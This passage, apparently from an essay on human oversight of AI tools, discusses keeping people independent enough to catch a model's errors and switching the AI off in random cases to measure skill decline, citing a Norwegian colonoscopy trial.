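Good evidence doesn't help if nobody has time to look at it, so the volume of work matters as much as the quality of the feedback. The person and the AI also have to remain different enough to disagree. A person who has learned most of what she knows from one model will mostly confirm that model's errors, and so will a second model that resembles it. What the person and the AI learn about each other also has to stay true long enough to be useful, and rapid updates can prevent this.

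An organisation can watch for several of these problems by switching the AI off in a small random sample of cases. It could then check whether people's skill is falling and whether their errors are becoming more like the AI's. It could also use people's answers in those cases as training data, since the current model would not have directly influenced them. But some people would go without help that works. In the Norwegian trial, the inexperienced endoscopists found a polyp in 39.5 percent of colonoscopies with AI and in 31.9 percent before they had it, so a clinic might reasonably have a senior colleague watch when the AI is off.
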